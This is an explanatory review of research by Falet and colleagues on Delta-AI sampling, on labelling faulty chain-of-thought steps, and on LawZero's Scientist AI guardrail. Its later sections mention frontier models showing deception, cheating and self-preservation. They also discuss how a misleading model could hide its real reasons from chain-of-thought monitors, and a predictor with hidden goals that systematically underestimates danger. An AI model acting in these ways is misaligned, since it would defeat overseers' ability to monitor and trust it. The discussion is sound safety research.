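The paper also doesn't compare Delta-AI with exact methods, which would work well on several of these graphs. Exact computation on a ladder stays easy however long the ladder is. A 16 by 16 grid needs tables of about 131,000 entries, which a computer can handle easily, although a 32 by 32 grid would need more than 8 billion. The synthetic results are good evidence that Delta-AI trains faster than the GFlowNet losses of 2023, but weaker evidence that it can sample from models that were previously out of reach.

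### Handwritten digits and human poses

In the main test on real data, the factors also had to be learned. Falet and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and arranged 164 latent variables in a pyramid, with 144 in the layer above the pixels, then 16, then 4. A generator network learned to produce images from the latent variables, and a sampler network learned to infer the latent variables from images. Training alternated between the two networks, with 100 updates per turn.

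Delta-AI was one of several ways to train the sampler. The others included:

- the three GFlowNet losses
- a mean-field method, which treats the latent variables as independent of each other once the image is known
- two forms of wake-sleep, an older approach that trains the sampler either on images invented by the generator or on weighted guesses about real ones
- Gibbs sampling, with no trained sampler at all

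Each method had 12 hours of training and five runs. Falet and colleagues judged them mainly by the probability the generator assigned to unseen digits, which Delta-AI improved fastest. Wake-sleep with weighted guesses came closest. The GFlowNet loss with partial credit was the slowest because it required scoring every incomplete assignment. Delta-AI took barely longer to train on many orders than on one.

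The graph was not very sparse among the latent variables, which the sampler had to fill in. It had only 8.9% of its possible edges overall, mainly because each latent variable connects to few pixels. But 59.8% of the possible edges between latent variables were present, giving each of the 164 about 97 neighbours, so a single flip involved more than half of them. Delta-AI still won, so it doesn't need an extremely sparse graph, but the experiment gives little evidence of how much it would gain from one.

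A smaller test used recordings of human poses, in which 24 joints each have three angles. The graph follows the skeleton, which branches without forming loops, so no extra edges are needed. Falet and colleagues took 100,000 poses and held out a fifth of them. Over three runs, Delta-AI's samples came to resemble the held-out poses faster than samples from models trained with the three GFlowNet losses. Angles are continuous, so a variable has no single opposite value to flip to. As the change to a variable gets smaller, the loss approaches score matching, a method used to train image generators, in which the model learns how the log probability changes as each variable moves.

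### Limits and later work

The method assumes that someone already knows which variables depend on which. This is reasonable for a skeleton or a physical lattice, but the pyramid used for the digits was a convenient assumption. Falet and colleagues suggested learning the graph along with the sampler but had not tried it.

They also warned that adding the extra edges makes some graphs dense. In an $n$ by $n$ grid, where no variable starts with more than four neighbours, the completed graph must contain a group of at least $n + 1$ variables that are all linked to each other. Each flip then involves more variables, so the method's advantage shrinks. They derived a way to estimate the update from one child at a time, but left the question of how much this helps to future work.

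Other researchers have cited Delta-AI more than they have built on it. *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets* (2024) cites it. Raykov and Veiga list it among the methods that use a model's structure to assign credit to individual choices, and describe their own use of structure as complementary. They train with trajectory balance, not Delta-AI's loss.

The GFlowNet losses that Delta-AI beat in 2023 are also no longer the strongest alternatives. In *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling*, Zykova-Myzina, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) adapted a popular reinforcement learning algorithm to GFlowNets. Their method matched or outperformed both trajectory balance and detailed balance on every problem they tested. They attribute part of trajectory balance's slowness to having to estimate $Z$, which Delta-AI never does.

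Diffusion samplers, which learn to fill in hidden values, have also advanced quickly. *Sampling from Energy distributions with Target Concrete Score Identity* (2025) described neural samplers for discrete problems as only beginning to emerge. In *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces*, He, Blessing and colleagues (2026) trained one on lattices of up to 2,500 sites. Their method hides some of the values in an assignment and trains a network to predict them. The training target is the probability of each possible value at a site given the values at all other sites, which they calculate by changing one site at a time. For a binary variable, this probability carries the same information as the factor side of Delta-AI's constraint.

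One of their tests used a 25 by 25 Ising model cold enough to have two equally likely clusters, one mostly +1 and the other mostly −1. *MDNS* (2025), an earlier diffusion sampler, found only one cluster. Its estimate of $\log Z$ was off by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the error expected from missing exactly half of the probability. The new sampler found both clusters, and its estimate was off by less than 0.001.

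The method from He and colleagues doesn't need a sparse graph, which removes Delta-AI's main restriction. But it generates complete assignments during training, and if the score can't be broken into local parts, it has to recompute the score for every possible change at every site. The researchers did not test Delta-AI, so it is unclear which method would be faster on a large sparse graph.

The idea of learning small local pieces has also reappeared in Bayesian statistics. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) trains networks to update one part of a large graphical model at a time, then uses them inside MCMC, so no network has to learn the whole distribution. On a model with latent variables, this was faster than NUTS, a widely used MCMC method.

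## Finding errors in a language model's reasoning, and the research at LawZero

A language model usually writes out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers a problem. People can read the steps to check the model's work. Some steps are wrong, and one early mistake can make everything after it wrong too. In a May 2025 paper on which Falet is joint first author, Kim and colleagues looked for a way to find the wrong steps without paying people to mark them. The paper became a poster at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

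Developers already train networks called process reward models to score individual reasoning steps. The training data usually needs a label for every step, often from a human. Some versions learn from final answers alone, but their scores then measure how much a step helps the model reach the right answer, and even a false step can help.

### One label per step

Kim and colleagues leave the chain as the model wrote it and give each step a latent variable, its veracity, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it isn't. One of their benchmarks, ProntoQA, consists of logic puzzles about invented creatures, so a model can't answer from memory. Suppose Polly is a jompus, jompuses are overcast, and the question is whether Polly is overcast. A faulty chain might run "Polly is a jompus", "jompuses are overcast", "Polly is not overcast", for which the correct labels are 1, 1, 0.

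The method scores a set of labels with the language model's own probabilities:

$$R(v) = P(v \mid x, z)\,P(y^* \mid x, z, v)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the chain, $v$ is the set of labels and $y^*$ is the right answer. The first factor is the probability of the labels given the question and the chain. The second is the probability of the right answer given the question, the chain and the labels.

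In the Polly example, with invented numbers, the model might give the labels 1, 1, 1 a probability of 0.3 and the correct labels, 1, 1, 0, a probability of 0.2. If "Polly is not overcast" is labeled 1, the right answer might have a probability of only 0.1, for a score of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If that step is labeled 0, the right answer might have a probability of 0.9, for a score of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The correct labels score higher because they make the right answer much more likely.

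The posterior is $R(v)$ divided by its sum over all possible labellings. That sum has $2^N$ terms for $N$ steps, but comparing two labellings requires only their scores.

A simpler approach would be to give the model the question, the right answer and the chain, and ask which steps are wrong. This would give the same posterior if a language model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' rule regardless of the order of the text. But they may not, and Kim and colleagues expect small models to be better at scoring a finished set of labels than at writing one.

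The method also assumes that labels with higher scores tend to be more accurate. To check this, the researchers took chains of seven steps and scored all 128 possible labellings of each. The correlation between score and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 across four models and two benchmarks, so the score is a useful guide, but the best-scoring labels can still be wrong.

### Searching for the labels, then learning them

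The search starts by going through the steps in order and giving each one whichever label scores better so far. It then repeats the following 200 times:

1. Pick a step at random and flip its label.
2. Score the new labelling.
3. Keep the change if the score went up. If it went down, keep the change with probability $(R(v')/R(v))^{1/T}$, where $v'$ is the new labelling, $v$ is the old one and $T$ is a "temperature" that falls during the search.

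If a flip cuts the score to 40% of its old value, the search accepts it 63% of the time at a temperature of 2, 40% at 1, and about once in 10,000 tries at 0.1. Accepting some flips that lower the score early lets the search leave a labelling that no single flip would improve. In tests, gradual cooling did slightly better than a constant temperature of 1, while a constant temperature of 0.1 left the search stuck.

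Delta-AI also flips one variable at a time, but each of its flips affects only a few factors. In a language model, a label can change the probability of everything written after it, so each flip requires rescoring the rest of the text. With a 4-billion-parameter model on one graphics card, 100 flips took about 7 seconds for a three-step chain and 13 seconds for an eleven-step one.

The search needs the right answer, which nobody has when a model is working on a new question. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the search on 5,000 ProntoQA problems and trained a second model to produce the resulting labels without seeing the answer, which is another use of amortized inference. One pass through the training data took 24 minutes for Qwen-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and further passes didn't help.

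All the training problems needed four deductions, or "hops". On 100 test problems, the trained Qwen-8B got 95.6% of the labels right for three-hop problems and 95.5% for five-hop ones. The untrained model got about 66% on both when prompted directly. The trained model was still accurate on longer chains than those in its training problems, although the puzzles were of the same type.

### How well the search works

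The main test used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks: ProntoQA, GSM8K (school maths problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). Nearly all the errors were artificial. ProntoQA's software can generate correct chains of reasoning. For the other two benchmarks, Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write chains leading to the right answer, and assumed that every step was correct. They then made about half the steps wrong by negating statements or changing numbers.

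They compared the search with four ways of asking the model for the labels directly. All four had the right answer and the same five worked examples as the search. These are the shares of labels that Qwen-8B recovered:

| Benchmark | Search | Best of the four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | 0.945 | 0.692 |
| GSM8K | 0.751 | 0.695 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.931 | 0.590 |

Guessing would score about 0.5. The search also beat every alternative with the other three models. With Qwen-8B on five-hop ProntoQA problems, the search got every label in the chain right 72% of the time, compared with 3% for the better of two alternatives.

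The advantage is much smaller in maths. Negating a false statement in a logic puzzle makes it true, but marking a calculation as wrong doesn't supply the right number. The search can also miss an error that has no effect on the answer. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. The spoiled first step gave the blue fibre as one bolt, and the search marked it correct. The later steps used the right figure anyway, so the answer didn't change, which may be why the search missed the error.

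The search may also make mistakes when labels depend on each other. In one logic puzzle, the right answer was that Max is not wooden, but the search accepted both "Numpuses are wooden" and "Max is wooden". Correcting only one of these labels would make the pair inconsistent, so a search that changes one label at a time may not correct both. But letting the search flip up to three neighbouring labels together barely changed the averages, so this problem is probably uncommon.

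Kim and colleagues also tested the search on errors that a model had made by itself. They had Qwen-4B write its own chains and used GPT-4.1's judgement of each step as the truth. The search agreed with GPT-4.1 on 92% of steps in ProntoQA and 86% in CommonsenseQA, compared with 74% and 59% when Qwen-4B was asked directly. This is encouraging, but it depends on GPT-4.1's judgements being correct. Using GPT-4.1 this way also suggests that a strong enough model can find errors when asked directly. The largest model used for the search in the paper had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than today's frontier models, so the search may be less necessary than these comparisons imply.

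### Using the labels to fix the reasoning

Finding a wrong step is most useful if it leads to a better answer. For ProntoQA, Kim and colleagues negated every step that the trained labeller marked as false, then had the model answer from the corrected reasoning. For CommonsenseQA, where negating a step often makes no sense, a second model used the labels to rewrite the reasoning. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

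| Test | No correction | Labels from asking the model | Labels from the trained labeller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial errors, three-hop ProntoQA, Qwen-8B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Artificial errors, five-hop ProntoQA, Qwen-8B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Natural errors, ProntoQA, Qwen-4B | 0.712 | 0.697 | 0.730 |
| Natural errors, CommonsenseQA, Qwen-4B | 0.741 | 0.749 | 0.756 |

Kim and colleagues put the largest gain at 25% in their text, but the figures in their table rise by 33 points. Either way, the artificial test favors the method. The questions are true-or-false, so 0.54 is barely better than guessing, and negating a step exactly undoes the researchers' change to it. With natural errors, the gains shrink to less than two points. Kim and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck is now the model's ability to write better reasoning.

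They also warn that accuracy can depend on the kind of error and that the method needs much broader testing on natural errors. They propose using it for monitoring but did not test it on a model that was trying to mislead anyone. Such a model would be harder to monitor, because a chain of reasoning can consist entirely of true statements and still leave out the real reason for the answer, an omission that labels for individual steps wouldn't reveal.

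### LawZero and Scientist AI

Bengio wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that he founded the nonprofit because of growing evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation in frontier models. According to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, he had started the work in spring 2024, and LawZero had about 40 staff by July 2026. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to other developers' models and blocks harmful actions.

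The guardrail would rely on Scientist AI, which LawZero wants to train to explain and predict the world without goals of its own. Bengio compares it to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main design choices. The first is to present most text in the training data as a claim that someone made, and to treat whether the claim is true as a latent variable that the system must estimate. A user can then ask how likely the claim is to be true, instead of getting what a person would probably say about it.

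The second choice is never to reward a prediction for its consequences during training. The system learns from a fixed dataset, and nobody adjusts or selects the system based on what happened after people used its answers. It can predict the effects of actions, including its own answers, but training does not reward it for influencing those effects.

The paper's safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit even behind the guardrail:

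$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of predictors at any given level of error that are dangerous before training, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines. Nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ directly, so the argument depends on reasons to think that both are small.

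Training might still produce a network with hidden goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that very few predictors do this, and that nothing in the training signal favours those that do. In their example, a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements, each with a 1% chance, has a probability of $10^{-20000}$. The calculation holds only if the mistakes are independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A single learned tendency to underestimate one type of harm could cause thousands of mistakes together. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the harmful errors were ones that training barely penalises.

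LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, states that this is not an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

### Falet's part in LawZero's research

Falet is not one of the safety paper's 16 authors. Bengio and colleagues don't thank him or cite the veracity paper, though they do thank Whitammer, his joint first author on Delta-AI. Falet is also not an author of any of the three papers listed on LawZero's *Research* page in November 2026. His MATS profile credits him with contributing to the foundations of "guaranteed-safe AI" but names no specific work. He may well have contributed to research that LawZero hasn't published.

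The closest documented link between Falet and Scientist AI is MATS's *LawZero* page, which lists him as one of seven mentors. Some of the projects contribute directly to Scientist AI. One would use amortized inference, including GFlowNets, to estimate how uncertain a predictor is, which is close to his work on Delta-AI. Another would test whether language models generalise better when the sources of their training text are explicit. The page doesn't match mentors to projects, so he may not supervise either. A second MATS page, for a LawZero stream in the winter 2027 programme, lists four mentors, and Falet is not among them.

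The veracity paper also has ties to LawZero. Bengio and Oliver Richardson co-wrote both it and the safety paper, and Kim and colleagues thank Joumana Ghosn, Pierre-Luc St-Charles and Marc-Antoine Rondeau, who all now work at LawZero. The veracity paper appears to be Falet's most recent as a first author. He doesn't seem to have given a talk or published a post on AI risk.

Both papers treat a statement as something that a person or model produced, and its truth as a separate unknown, although neither draws the connection between them. Bengio's launch text comes closer to the veracity paper, since it describes Scientist AI's "honest chains-of-thoughts" as latent variables that explain what people observe. Kim and colleagues, however, infer whether a step is true from the known answer to a question, and their labeller learned from thousands of such answers. Scientist AI would have to infer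 whether a claim is true from a much larger body of text, most of it without known answers.

Both methods also depend on labels keeping their ordinary meaning. In the veracity paper, a label's meaning could in principle drift from "this step is true" towards "this step makes the right answer more likely", because the score rewards both. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio (2025) what might prove hardest about Scientist AI, and he named a similar risk, that the meaning of the latent variables might drift. He had arguments against this but couldn't rule it out, and he suggested tests comparing the system's use of language with an ordinary model's.

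Scientist AI's training is also meant to make its probabilities consistent, so that a direct estimate matches one calculated through possible explanations. Some ordinary models already come close. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven frontier models for the probability of an event, then for the probabilities needed to calculate it through a hidden cause. The two results differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that rewording the questions didn't remove. Potash did not test labels on reasoning steps. But if a model's probabilities were fully consistent, asking it which steps are wrong would give the same posterior as the score behind Kim and Falet's search, so the search may add less as models improve.
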